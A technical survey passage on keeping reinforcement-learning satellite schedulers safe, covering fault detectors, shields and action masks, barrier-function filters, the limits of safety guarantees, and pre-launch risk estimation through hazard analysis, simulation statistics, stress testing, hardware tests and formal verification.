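Ludwig, Tuohy and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trusted Long-Duration Satellite Autonomy*, combined a learned scheduler with detectors of the last kind. They trained two detectors on data from a simulated satellite that photographs long strips of ground, then raised the friction in its wheels to about ten times the manufacturer's specification, which caused some images to fail. One detector, which measures how readings vary over time, reliably recognised the fault and, after some tuning, gave no false alarms. The other, which looks for unusual combinations of readings at a single moment, missed the fault. The test data contained 50 normal orbits and only three with the fault, so the result is encouraging but provides little evidence about reliability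 over years.

In Nagano and Schaub's study, ten times the normal friction had little effect. The difference may come from the task, because scanning a strip requires precise control throughout, while taking a single picture requires the satellite to be steady only for a moment. The two studies may also define friction differently.

Safe mode protects the satellite, but Ludwig and colleagues note that it can stop observations for days or weeks while operators find the cause and restore normal settings. A satellite that stops for one week loses as many pictures as one that flies for ten weeks with a fault that reduces its pictures by 10%. A broken wheel-speed sensor reduced the pictures from Nagano and Schaub's first policy by no more than about 10%, so a full stop could lose more pictures than the fault would. Operators would still need to deal with the sensor before the wheel spins too fast.

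A dead reaction wheel is different because continuing the mission yields few pictures and puts the satellite at risk. Even then, safe mode helps only if the satellite can still point its solar panels without that wheel, for example with thrusters, magnetic coils or the remaining wheels.

Ludwig and colleagues want to add a program that chooses between these extremes. When a detector reports a weak wheel, the program could restrict the scheduler to targets that need only gentle turns. It would avoid irreversible actions, such as switching permanently to a backup wheel. They have designed this program but not yet built it.

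## Shields and action masks that block unsafe choices

A shield replaces only one decision at a time, whereas safe mode stops the whole mission. A satellite with a shield can therefore resume taking pictures as soon as its battery and reaction wheels have recovered. The shield is a separate program between the policy and the flight software, so engineers can add it without retraining the network.

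*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes two places to put this check. A post-shield checks the action the policy has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. A pre-shield, or action mask, removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. The main studies of satellite schedulers tested post-shields.

### A charging rule written by hand

The simplest shield in Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub's 90-orbit tests consists of two rules. It desaturates the wheels when any wheel passes 70% of its maximum speed, and it charges the battery when the state of charge falls below a threshold. In sunlight, the threshold is

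P_t = P_min + e_d P_d − t_e P_c

P_min is a reserve of 25%. The next term, the eclipse's length e_d multiplied by the discharge rate P_d, estimates how much charge the satellite will use in the coming eclipse. The last term, the time left before the eclipse t_e multiplied by the charging rate P_c, is the charge it can gain before the eclipse begins.

The formula measures time in orbits, and both rates are 1.0, or one full battery per orbit. For a 160 Wh battery and a 95-minute orbit, that is about 101 W in each direction. AVS Lab's published code also keeps the threshold from falling below the reserve, however far away the eclipse is.

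A 35-minute eclipse lasts 0.37 of an orbit, so the rule expects it to use 37% of the battery.

| Time until the eclipse | Charge threshold |
|---|---|
| 35 minutes or more | 25% |
| 20 minutes | 41% |
| 10 minutes | 51% |
| 5 minutes | 57% |
| 0 minutes | 62% |

Suppose a satellite has 50% charge 20 minutes before this eclipse, and taking pictures drains 0.2 percentage points per minute. The threshold is 41%, so the policy can keep taking pictures. Eight minutes later, the charge is 48.4% and the threshold has risen to 49.2%, so the shield turns the panels to the Sun. If the satellite charges at the expected rate for the remaining 12 minutes, it enters the eclipse with 61% and leaves it with about 24%, just under the reserve.

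A picture can take up to five minutes, which is too long to leave a low battery unchecked. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub therefore ran the shield every 60 seconds and let it interrupt a task in progress.

The estimate of 37% is reasonable if the satellite's base load is 80 W, since the satellite would then use 36% during the busy eclipse calculated earlier. If the base load is 20 W, it would use only 14% during the same eclipse, and the rule would force much more charging than the satellite needs.

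The rule never forces charging during an eclipse, when charging would have no effect. It also doesn't stop the policy from taking pictures then, so an unusually large number of them can use up part of the reserve.

The wheel rule has a more serious gap because it checks the current wheel speed but not how the chosen action will change that speed. A wheel at 1,000 rpm is below the 70% threshold of 1,050 rpm, so the rule allows the next picture. If that picture needs a 60-degree turn at full torque in the direction that speeds the wheel up, the wheel would need to reach about 1,600 rpm within 25 seconds and would pass its 1,500 rpm limit before the next check.

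In AVS Lab's example run, a policy trained for fewer than 400 steps drained the spacecraft's battery after 71 minutes, even with this shield active. The example runs the shield only when the policy chooses a new task, which may have contributed to the failure. AVS Lab describes the rule as a good compromise between performance and safety, but warns that it can fail in cases that are hard to predict.

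### Estimating a safety model

Reed and colleagues wanted a shield that examines the likely result of each action. They started from the safety part of their temporal-logic formula, which sets limits of 20% charge and 80% of maximum wheel speed.

The full simulator can have thousands of variables, far too many to calculate the consequences of every action in every state. Reed and colleagues kept only the satellite's rotation rate, wheel speed and state of charge. They divided each into ranges and treated each combination of ranges as one state, which gave a safety model with 100 states.

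They then used Basilisk to estimate how the satellite moves between these states. For each state and each of the four actions, they ran 10,000 simulations, choosing details such as the satellite's orientation at random. If 300 of the 10,000 runs ended in a particular state, that transition has a probability of 3% in the model.

This required about four million simulations. If each lasted one three-minute decision step, they covered nearly 23 years of simulated flight. The simulations are run once, on the ground. On board, the shield only has to look up the allowed actions for the current state in a small table.

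### Three ways to compute the shield

Reed and colleagues computed three shields from this model. Each compares an estimated risk with a threshold, which was 5% in the tests.

The one-step shield allows an action if the probability of breaking a safety limit in the next step is below the threshold. This protects the satellite for one step, but the action may lead to a state where every option is dangerous.

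The two-step shield also avoids such dead ends. It first marks the states that break a limit as unsafe. It then also marks as unsafe every state in which all actions have at least a 5% chance of leading to an unsafe state, and repeats this until no more states qualify. Each allowed action then has more than a 95% chance of reaching a state that also has an allowed action.

The Q-optimal shield looks further ahead by calculating, for every state, the probability of breaking a limit within a chosen number of steps if the satellite always takes the safest action. It allows an action if this probability, averaged over the states the action may lead to, is below the threshold.

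A small invented example shows how the three can disagree. Suppose a satellite's battery can be comfortable, low or unsafe, and the model contains these probabilities:

| Battery now | Action | Comfortable next | Low next | Unsafe next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable | Take a picture | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Comfortable | Charge | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| Low | Take a picture | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Low | Charge | 72% | 20% | 8% |

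When the battery is comfortable, the one-step shield allows a picture because the battery can't become unsafe in a single step. The two-step shield blocks the picture because it has a 10% chance of leaving the battery low. This shield treats "low" as unsafe because both actions exceed the 5% threshold in that state.

Whether the Q-optimal shield allows the picture depends on how many steps ahead it calculates risk. For only one step after the picture, the risk is 10% × 8% = 0.8%, and the shield allows it. Over 90 steps, even a satellite that always charges has about an 8% chance of becoming unsafe. No action's risk is then below the threshold, so the shield chooses the safest action and the satellite charges all the time.

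*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that an unlikely event becomes nearly certain given enough time, so a shield with an infinite horizon can become almost as strict as one that permits no risk. Reed and colleagues found that older methods, which permit no risk, blocked every action in their safety model.

### Shields in the five-image task

Reed and colleagues tested the shields on their five-image task, again in 1,000 runs, each with 90 decisions.

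Without a shield, the policy rewarded only for imaging broke a safety limit in 55.3% of runs. With a shield, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 0.6%, and no satellite was lost. But the shielded satellite completed its task in only about 80% of runs, down from 92.7%, because the shield often interrupted it.

The table gives the range of results across the three shields.

| Reward in training | Shield in training | Task completed | Safety limit broken | Overrides per successful run, out of 90 decisions |
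|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging only | No | 79–82% | 0.2–0.6% | 13–14 |
| Imaging and safety | No | 85–86% | 0.4–0.9% | About 4 |
| Imaging only | Yes | 62–65% | 0.5–1.0% | 41–44 |
| Imaging and safety | Yes | 73–75% | 0.2–1.2% | 47–49 |

The best results came from a policy that learned about safety without a shield and then ran with one. The shield reduced its task completion by only about five percentage points, because the policy already charged the battery and desaturated the reaction wheels at sensible times and rarely had to be interrupted.

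Policies that trained with a shield did much worse. Across all runs, including unsuccessful ones, the shield overrode more than half of their actions. Reed and colleagues did not penalize overrides, so training did little to teach these policies when to charge. If a policy chose to take a picture with a low battery, the shield charged the battery instead and the satellite survived.

Replacing actions can also distort training. If the policy chooses to take a picture and the shield substitutes charging, the training program may credit the picture with the benefits of charging. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the action that the shield selected.

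Penalizing the policy each time the shield overrides it, as in Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub's article of August 2026, encourages it to choose safe actions itself. AVS Lab's example sets the penalty at 0.1 points, a tenth of the value of the most important picture. That is small enough for the policy to keep exploring, but the penalties add up if the shield overrides it every few minutes.

### Ninety orbits with a shield

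Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub tested the hand-written shield and the three computed shields on their imaging satellite for 90 orbits. Without a shield, about half the satellites running the ordinary policy failed. The survival rate was 99.67% with the hand-written shield, 99.8% with the two-step and Q-optimal shields, and 100% with the one-step shield.

These percentages are consistent with 600 runs per shield, which would mean two failures with the hand-written rule, one each with the two-step and Q-optimal shields, and none with the one-step shield. Such small differences can't show which shield is safest. The one-step shield has the weakest theoretical guarantee of the three computed ones, so its lack of failures is probably luck.

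The shields differed more clearly in how often they overrode the policy.

| Policy | Overrides by computed shields | Overrides by hand-written shield | Survival with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.6–6.0% | 1.5–1.6% | 99.67–100% |
| Trained with external torque | Below 3.7% | 0.75% | 100% |
| Trained without battery or wheel limits | 37–38% | 27% | 99.5–100% |

The hand-written rule probably needs fewer overrides because it takes the next eclipse into account. A satellite with 35% charge and an hour of sunlight ahead can safely take another picture, and the rule allows it. The safety model that Reed and colleagues describe includes the battery's charge but not the time until the next eclipse, so a shield computed from it has to treat this satellite like one about to enter an eclipse.

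The overrides reduced the reward per orbit, but the shielded satellites collected more in total because they operated for longer. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub also compared the shielded satellites with only the unshielded ones that survived all 90 orbits. The two groups collected similar rewards, which suggests that the shield reduces reward only slightly. The comparison may slightly favour the unshielded group, since the survivors could have had easier orbits or starting conditions.

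With a shield, the spacecraft usually survived even under the policy that had never learned to charge. With 1,000 or 2,000 targets, this policy collected more reward than the other two under three of the shields. With more targets it collected less than they did, because it charged only when the shield forced it to, sometimes over a region full of targets, while the others had learned to charge over emptier regions.

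In their 2026 article, Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub reached similar conclusions about performance. They found that shielded policies did about as well as the best unshielded ones while breaking fewer safety limits. Policies trained with safety limits still outperformed those trained without them, so a shield can prevent failures but doesn't make a poorly trained scheduler perform well.

### Masking actions before the choice

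An action mask works inside the policy's final calculation. The network gives every action a score l, and the software normally converts these scores into probabilities:

probability of action a = e^(l_a) / (sum of e^l over all actions)

The mask m is a list with a 1 for each allowed action and a 0 for each forbidden one. The software adds log(m) to the action scores. Since log(1) is zero, an allowed action keeps its score. A forbidden action's score becomes minus infinity, so its probability is zero.

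For example, suppose a network scores taking a picture at 2, charging at 1 and desaturation at 0. Without a mask, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. If a mask forbids the picture, charging rises to 73% and desaturation to 27%. The network's scores still determine the probabilities of the remaining actions.

A mask is useful when several safe actions remain because it lets the policy choose the most useful one, whereas a post-shield usually picks a replacement by its own rule. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a post-shield but gets a result similar to a mask's. Its learning method estimates a value for every action, so the software can select the highest-valued action that the shield permits.

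With the hand-written satellite rule, the difference disappears in flight, because the mask forbids all 34 actions except charging when the battery is too low. The difference still matters during training, because the training program updates the network using the masked probabilities and so credits the action that the satellite carried out.

Masks also suit rules that apply to any scheduler, learned or not, such as a ban on pointing a telescope near the Sun. The ground-based scheduler for the Carruthers observatory uses masks this way. Zhang and colleagues included a do-nothing action so that the mask always leaves at least one choice.

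A mask has two weaknesses on a satellite. First, it acts only when the policy makes a decision, so it can't stop a five-minute imaging task if the battery gets too low after two minutes. The post-shields in the 90-orbit tests avoid this problem because they check the satellite every 60 seconds, even during a task. Second, a policy trained with a mask wasn't trained on the situations the mask prevented, so it may behave badly if engineers later remove or loosen the mask.

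### Filters for continuous commands

A learned attitude controller commands a torque, which can take any value within the motor's range, rather than choosing from a list of 35 actions. Engineers can protect such a controller with runtime assurance, a filter that checks every command and changes any that are unsafe.

McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering*, used a filter that changes the command as little as possible. If the controller asks for u_des, the filter finds the command u that minimises

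‖u_des − u‖²

while satisfying all the safety conditions. If the requested command is already safe, the filter passes it on unchanged.

The safety conditions come from control barrier functions. A barrier function B is positive while the satellite is within a limit and zero at the limit. The filter requires

dB/dt ≥ −αB

so B may fall quickly while the limit is far away, but must fall ever more slowly as it gets close. The constant α sets how late the filter starts to intervene.

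For a wheel with momentum h and a limit h_max, the barrier function is B = h_max − h. The motor's torque τ increases h, so the condition becomes

τ ≤ α (h_max − h)

A wheel's momentum is proportional to its speed, so this is also a speed limit. The table shows how it applies to the simulated satellite's wheels, with α set to 0.1 per second.

| Wheel speed | Momentum left before the limit | Largest torque that may speed the wheel up |
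|---|---|---|
| 1,200 rpm | 2.5 N·m·s | 0.2 N·m (the motor's own maximum) |
| 1,400 rpm | 0.83 N·m·s | 0.083 N·m |
| 1,490 rpm | 0.083 N·m·s | 0.008 N·m |
| 1,500 rpm | 0 | 0 |

The filter still allows full braking torque at every speed in the table. It reacts many times during a turn and can keep the wheel below its limit throughout, whereas the scheduler's hand-written rule does not account for the next turn.

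In *Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Reaction Wheel Constraints*, Alipour Shahraki and Lessard (2024) simulated this method on a much smaller satellite. Its wheels could store 0.50 N·m·s of angular momentum and produce 0.123 N·m of torque, and the controller recalculated its command ten times per second. The controller was conventional, but the wheel condition would be the same for a learned one.

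The proof assumes that the filter adjusts the torque continuously. With a large α, ten corrections per second may be too few. If α is 20 per second and a wheel on the small satellite holds 0.495 N·m·s, the condition allows a torque of 0.1 N·m. Held for a tenth of a second, that torque adds 0.01 N·m·s and takes the wheel to 0.505, above its limit. With α at 1 per second, the wheel would gain only 0.0005 N·m·s in that time.

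Alipour Shahraki and Lessard's filter treats the wheel's speed limit as a strict condition and lets the controller miss its pointing target when the two conflict. Their design leaves out external torque. Near the limit, external torque can't make the filtered wheel spin too fast, but it can turn the satellite's body because the wheel no longer absorbs the momentum. The filter can't desaturate the wheels, so the satellite still needs another way to do that.

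Battery limits are harder to express as a torque condition. The charge depends on the angle of the solar panels, which depends on the rotation rate, which depends on the torque. The filter therefore has to differentiate the barrier function for stored energy three times before the torque appears in the equation.

McQuinn and colleagues applied several such conditions at once to a simulated CubeSat, including limits on heat, power, rotation rate and forbidden pointing directions. These can conflict, for example when the antenna has to face the ground while the panels need to face the Sun. The filter can then relax the less important conditions, but its calculation penalizes this so heavily that it does so only when no command satisfies them all. At least one condition has to remain strict, and the designers must decide in advance which limits the satellite may break first.

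Runtime assurance can also help people supervise a satellite. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy* (2025) describes a system that displays both the command the learned agent chose and the safe command the satellite carried out. If the two often differ, the operator can switch to another agent trained before the mission.

### What the guarantee covers

Papers often say that shields "guarantee" safety. For the computed satellite shields, the guarantee is a probability per decision, and it applies only to the safety model. Reed and colleagues note this limit, since they estimated the model's probabilities from simulations.

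If the policy took a 5% risk at every decision, its chance of staying within the limits for 90 decisions would be 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%. The Q-optimal shield has a similar problem, because it calculates risk assuming that the satellite will take the safest actions from then on, but the policy can take another risk at the next step. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes this as a known drawback of letting the policy choose freely whenever a safe way out remains.

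The satellites in the tests stayed within their limits in about 99% of runs, far better than this bound. Most decisions involved much less than a 5% risk. The limits also included a safety margin, since a satellite with 19% charge has broken the rule but still has power.

The safety model can be wrong about an individual satellite because it averages over the variables it leaves out. Suppose one of its ranges covers charges from 20% to 40%, and an imaging step drains three percentage points in darkness and none in sunlight. About 38% of the simulations take place in darkness, and in 15% of those the satellite starts within three points of the limit. Taking a picture then breaks the limit in 5.7% of all simulations, so the shield blocks pictures throughout this range, even for a satellite with 39% charge in full sunlight, which has no risk of breaking the limit.

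The opposite error is more dangerous. If darkness were slightly rarer in the simulations, the average could fall to 4%, and the shield would allow pictures throughout the range. It would then let a satellite with 21% charge take a picture in the dark, which is certain to break the limit.

Averaging also hides how long darkness lasts, because the model draws each step independently from the same probabilities. If 38% of steps are dark, the model gives twelve dark steps in a row a probability of about nine in a million. With three-minute steps, that is a 36-minute eclipse, which a real satellite can go through on every orbit. Including the time until the next eclipse in the model would avoid this error but require more states and more simulations.

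The model also leaves out the directions of the wheel speeds and uses only their overall size. A wheel at 1,100 rpm would speed up to about 1,700 rpm for a 60-degree turn one way, but slow to about 500 rpm for the same turn the other way. The shield has to allow or block both turns, so it blocks many harmless ones. Reed and colleagues think the missing directions make their shields more cautious than necessary, and they suspect this caution is why the three algorithms performed so similarly.

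More simulations of the same kind would not correct these errors. With 10,000 runs, an estimated probability of 5% is already accurate to about 0.2 percentage points. The larger uncertainty is whether the random starting conditions resemble those that the policy creates in flight, and whether the simulated hardware behaves like the real satellite. Lu and colleagues similarly conclude that, across the field, a safety claim depends on its assumptions and on how engineers implement the method.

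An accurate model can become wrong as hardware fails or ages. In Nagano and Schaub's fault tests, forced charging often failed to save a satellite that couldn't turn its panels to the Sun. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proposes a shield that keeps updating its model with new data. This could help with a slowly ageing battery, but the method also needs data about actions that the current shield forbids, and collecting that data could mean deliberately risking the only spacecraft.

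### When no safe action is left

A shield can choose only among the satellite's available actions, and sometimes none of them is safe. Suppose the satellite enters a 35-minute eclipse with 25% charge, or 40 Wh, and draws 80 W. Its battery will be empty after 30 minutes, whether it takes pictures, desaturates or tries to charge. The shield would have had to act before the eclipse, which it couldn't do if the satellite started in this state or a fault drained the battery unexpectedly.

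The computed shields have fallback rules for such states. The one-step and two-step shields choose the action most likely to return the satellite to a safe state, and the Q-optimal shield follows the policy with the lowest overall risk. These rules are sensible, but the 5% threshold no longer applies. AVS Lab's masking code instead allows every action if the mask forbids them all. This can't happen with the hand-written rule, which always leaves one action available, but with a stricter mask the policy would lose its protection in the most dangerous states.

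For some tasks, engineers can design the shield so that a safe action always exists. Stephenson and Schaub, in *Safe, Autonomous Multi-Agent Inspection of Space Objects Leveraging Relative Orbit Dynamics*, did this for a spacecraft that flies around another object to photograph it. Their shield allows a thruster firing only if the new path would never lead to a collision, even if the spacecraft then stopped responding. If the next firing is unsafe, the spacecraft can skip it and stay on its present path, which the shield has already checked.

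In 1,000 simulated inspections by a single spacecraft, this shield changed about 36% of the firings and reduced the collision rate from 1% to zero. Most changes were small, and the average inspection took about a quarter of an orbit longer. When two spacecraft worked together without having trained for it, the shield reduced the collision rate from 15% to zero.

A satellite's base load keeps draining its battery even when the satellite does nothing, so doing nothing isn't a safe fallback. The closest equivalent is to switch off equipment until the Sun returns. In the 25% example, cutting the load to 20 W would leave more than enough energy for the eclipse. But none of the Colorado schedulers has an action for switching equipment off, so their shields can't select it. Switching off the reaction wheels to save power would also remove attitude control, and the satellite might leave the eclipse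 with its panels facing away from the Sun.

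## Estimating the risk before launch

Nearly all of the Colorado group's simulated satellites with a shield survived 90 orbits, about six days. A real imaging satellite usually has to last years, and engineers have to judge before launch whether its scheduler is safe enough. They can work out on paper how each command could cause harm, simulate thousands of flights, search for the worst case, test the network on real hardware, and try to prove that the network meets a safety condition. These methods catch different errors, and none has yet shown that a learned scheduler would keep a satellite alive for five years.

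### How each command could cause harm

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is the older of two common methods. As *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) explains, engineers list the ways each function of a system can fail, estimate the risk of each failure, and deal with the highest risks first. They usually rank failures by multiplying scores from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection.

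For example, suppose a wheel-speed sensor can stick at a low reading, so that the shield never desaturates that wheel. An engineer might score this failure 9 for severity, 2 for frequency and 8 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 144. A noisy temperature sensor that scores 2, 8 and 3 gets only 48, although it fails far more often.

FMEA suits hardware, but it can miss a scheduler's bad decisions because they don't require any part to fail. The network may work exactly as trained and still schedule one picture too many before an eclipse. *Satellite System Safety Analysis Using STPA*, a thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that methods based on failures are inadequate for judging the safety of a whole system. It proposes system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem.

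In STPA, engineers draw the control loop and then look for unsafe control actions. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) defines these as commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. A command can be unsafe because the scheduler gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too early or too late. For the imaging satellite, part of the list might look like this:

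| Command | Dangerous to give when | Dangerous to omit when | Dangerous timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a picture | The turn needs more momentum than a wheel can still store | Never; the satellite only loses a picture | Just before an eclipse with a low battery |
| Charge | Turning to the Sun would saturate a wheel | The battery can't last through the next eclipse | Too late to store enough energy |
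| Desaturate | The thruster settings are wrong | A wheel is close to its limit | Thrusters stop while the wheels keep braking |
| Downlink | The battery is nearly empty | Pictures are filling memory that the computer needs | After the ground station is out of reach |

Engineers can turn each entry into a test. For example, they could start the simulation with a wheel at 1,000 rpm, offer the policy a valuable target 60 degrees away, and check whether the policy or the shield prevents the turn. Random simulations might rarely produce this combination. The entry about wrong thruster settings describes what destroyed Hitomi, and it would also apply to a satellite with a learned scheduler.

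A hazard list contains only the dangers its writers think of, and the scores they assign are judgements. *LLMSat* (2024) includes a scored risk table for a spacecraft run by a language model. The risk that the agent puts the spacecraft in an unsafe state scores 12 (3 × 4), as do the risks that it uses up fuel or another non-renewable resource and that it misunderstands its mission. The highest score among these kinds of error is 16, for the risk that the agent loses coherence over a long mission. These scores can help a team decide which risks to work on first, but they can't be converted into a probability of losing the spacecraft.

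### Six days of simulation and five years of flight

Engineers can estimate that probability by simulating the satellite many times with random starting conditions and counting the failures. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub's published percentages imply 600 runs for each combination of policy and shield. This is consistent with 50 runs for each combination of six target counts and two layouts, with the targets either spread evenly over the globe or clustered around cities.

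With the one-step shield, the ordinary policy had no failures in its 600 runs. That is good evidence of a low risk, but the risk need not be zero. If each run fails with probability p, the chance that n runs all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For n = 600, the chance of seeing no failures is 5% when p is about 0.5%. A higher risk would have made at least one failure more than 95% likely, so the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 0.5% per run.

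Five years contain about 307 periods of 90 orbits, each lasting about 5.9 days. If every period carries the same risk, independently of the others, a satellite with a risk of 0.5% per period has a five-year survival probability of

0.995³⁰⁷ ≈ 21%

So 600 runs without a failure don't rule out losing almost four in five satellites within five years. The shields that failed once or twice look worse, but their results hardly differ from a perfect score.

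| Failures in 600 runs | Survival over 90 orbits | Best estimate of five-year survival | Lowest five-year survival compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 21% |
| 1 | 99.83% | 60% | 9% |
| 2 | 99.67% | 36% | 4% |

The policy trained with external torque had no failures in 2,400 runs across the four shields. Treating the four shields as a single system would raise the lowest five-year survival probability compatible with the results to about 68%. But a satellite would fly with only one of these shields, and the runs may be less independent than they appear, for example if all four shields faced the same random starting conditions.

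To be 95% confident that a satellite has a 99% chance of lasting five years, engineers must show that its risk of failure is below about 0.0033% per period. That requires roughly 92,000 runs without a failure, or about 1,500 years of simulated flight.

This is a lot of simulation, but it is feasible. Basilisk usually runs at 500 to 1,000 times real time, so the 32 processor cores that the Colorado group used for training would finish in about two and a half to five weeks. A large computing centre could do it in days. Strictly, though, the engineers would have to start again whenever they retrained the policy or changed the shield, and a single failure would require still more runs.

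Assuming constant risk and independent periods may make the estimated risk too high or too low. A test can begin with the battery at only 40%, which a satellite already in flight would not face every six days. If some failures come from such starts, the estimate is too high. It is too low if the battery and wheels wear out, because the risk then grows from year to year. A long-lasting fault also makes the periods dependent on each other, since a satellite that starts one period with a weak wheel will start the next with it too.

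Simulating whole missions would avoid both assumptions. About 300 simulated five-year missions without a failure would support the same claim as 92,000 six-day runs, and would take the same amount of simulated flight time. This works only if the simulator includes ageing and the faults that build up over five years, which the 90-orbit tests left out.

An average over many settings can also hide a dangerous one. Each combination of target count and layout had only 50 runs. Even 50 runs without a failure leave an upper bound of 5.8% on the chance of failure per six days, so they are weak evidence of how long a satellite would last if its customers always asked for 10,000 targets near cities. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub describe 90 orbits as far short of a typical mission and as an initial baseline.

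### Rare failures with fewer runs

Most flights in an ordinary random simulation are uneventful, so rare-event methods simulate dangerous flights more often and then correct the risk estimate for this oversampling.

In importance sampling, engineers simulate a dangerous condition more often than it occurs in flight. Suppose an unusually strong external torque occurs in one real flight in 1,000 but in one simulated flight in ten. Each simulated failure under that torque then counts as a hundredth of a failure in the risk estimate. This weighting lets the engineers observe many more failures without overstating the risk.

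Another method, called splitting, divides the path to failure into stages. Suppose one run in ten drains the battery to 40%. The program saves the satellite's condition at that point, makes many copies and simulates each one further. If one copy in ten reaches 25%, one in ten of those reaches 10%, and one in ten of those runs out completely, the overall probability is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

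Ordinary simulation needs around a million runs to estimate a probability of one in 10,000 to within about 10%. Under ideal conditions, splitting needs about 14,400 partial runs, with 3,600 in each of four stages.

The copies must be able to develop differently. The Colorado simulator is deterministic, so identical copies under a deterministic policy would all end the same way. Engineers would have to add varying torque, sensor noise or new customer requests, or slightly vary the starting conditions.

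The stages must also match the way the satellite fails. If they follow only the battery's charge, the program runs no extra simulations of a satellite with a full battery and a nearly saturated wheel. The risk estimate can then be far too low, even when it looks precise. Importance sampling has the same weakness if the engineers exaggerate the wrong condition.

### Searching for the most likely failure

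Engineers can look for the most likely way a satellite could fail instead of estimating how often it fails. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) does this with reinforcement learning. A second learning program controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as sensor noise, and searches for the most likely sequence that causes a failure.

The probability of a sequence of independent disturbances is the product of their individual probabilities. If the battery can be emptied by a single sensor error with a probability of one in a million, or by four small disturbances with a probability of one in ten each, the four disturbances together are 100 times more likely (one in 10,000), so the search should rank that sequence higher.

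The method treats the system under test as a black box, so it works even on a neural network that nobody can interpret. One version needs only control of the simulator's random number generator. Lee tested it on a prototype collision warning system for aircraft, searching for likely ways that two aircraft could come dangerously close. Another version looks for situations in which one system fails and a second does not. Engineers could use this to check whether retraining a scheduler has introduced a new weakness.

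In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) applied adaptive stress testing to a network that chooses where a small satellite should point. A conventional controller carries out the turn. The satellite has to keep a sensor aimed in a given direction while staying at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. They also used combinatorial testing, which systematically tries combinations of conditions, and ran both kinds of test on a simple model before using more detailed simulation.

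When the search finds a failure, engineers can replay it in full and correct it. They learn much less if it finds none, because a longer search or a different kind of disturbance might have found one. The probability of a failure it finds is only a lower limit on the total risk, because the satellite may fail in many other ways.

### Tests with flight hardware

A processor-in-the-loop test runs the network on the kind of processor that will fly, while another computer simulates the rest of the satellite. The simulator sends an observation, the processor returns an action, and the simulator calculates what happens next. Hobbs and colleagues point out that many traditional tests use recorded data instead. Such a test can show that the software runs, but the data doesn't respond to the scheduler's actions, so the recorded battery level doesn't drop when the scheduler takes another picture.

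Their processor tests showed that the network sent commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns, and that the commanded attitudes were calculated incorrectly. Such mistakes lie in the connection between the network and the spacecraft, so they can cause a network to fail even if it scored well in training.

Computing speed is unlikely to be a problem for a scheduler. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* reports that learned controllers for spacecraft inspection, and most of their safety filters, always finished in well under 2 milliseconds on commercial and radiation-tolerant processors. That is fast enough to control a spacecraft ten times per second, and the Colorado shields check the satellite only once a minute. Lu and colleagues ran a learned controller for magnetic coils on a much simpler chip, the STM32F407 microcontroller, and the simulated satellite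 responded much as it had in pure simulation.

A hardware-in-the-loop test adds real components such as wheels and sensors. Hobbs and colleagues used a twin of their satellite's attitude-control board to drive a set of real reaction wheels. The test included the board's processing and delays, but they still simulated the satellite's rotation. They had not yet injected faults or measured the force from the actuators, so the test could not show how the network would perform with a weak wheel.

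In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Satellite Guidance and Control*, Tammam (2025) tested learned controllers on a model satellite that could turn. He mounted a CubeSat with reaction wheels on a spherical air bearing, a nearly frictionless joint that floats on compressed air, and used a robotic arm to imitate its approach to another spacecraft. In 100 simulated trials, one of the controllers had finished an average of about 2.75 metres from its goal, with an orientation error below one degree. On the hardware, the controllers reduced the position error from about 110 metres to below 5 metres and kept the orientation within 5 degrees.

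A conventional controller had performed about as well as the learned one in simulation, but it could not stabilise the model satellite at all. This shows that two controllers can perform equally well in a simulator and very differently on hardware. It does not show that learned controllers are generally better, because better tuning might have fixed the conventional one.

Hardware tests are too few to measure a small risk. Before the flight, Hobbs and colleagues ran thousands of simple simulations but only ten processor tests and eight hardware tests. Eight tests would almost certainly reveal a fault that affects half of all runs, but would have only about an 8% chance of revealing one that affects 1%.

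Running many more hardware tests would take too long, because real wheels and batteries can't run faster than real time. A 90-orbit test would take six days, and 600 of them would occupy one test bench for almost ten years. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend reserving hardware tests for high-risk situations and final designs. For a scheduler, engineers could replay the worst few hours from the simulated search, such as a low battery just before an eclipse, with a real battery and power system.

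### What a proof covers

Formal verification tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a given range, including inputs that random testing would miss. For a scheduler's network, the property might be that charging gets the highest score whenever the charge is below 25% and the satellite is in sunlight.

A verification program can't test every input, so it calculates limits on the network's output. Suppose the network scores charging higher than imaging by 0.3 + a − b points, where a and b are the outputs of two neurons. Both outputs equal the input x, so the true difference is always 0.3. If x can be anything from 0 to 1 and the program calculates limits for each neuron separately, it has to allow for a = 0 and b = 1. It then calculates a possible difference of −0.7 and can't prove that charging always scores higher.

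The program can split the range of x into quarters and repeat the calculation for each. Within each quarter, a and b differ by at most 0.25, so the lead is at least 0.05 and the proof succeeds. This method is called branch and bound, and modern programs can apply it to many parts of a large network at once on graphics processors.

A proof about the network does not cover the rest of the satellite. A broken wheel can still cause the loss of the satellite even if the network always chooses "charge" when it should, and a shield may keep the satellite safe even if the network sometimes chooses badly. Survival depends on the battery never running out, which is a property of the closed loop of network, shield, controller and spacecraft. Lu and colleagues ask researchers to state whether they have verified the network alone or the whole closed loop.

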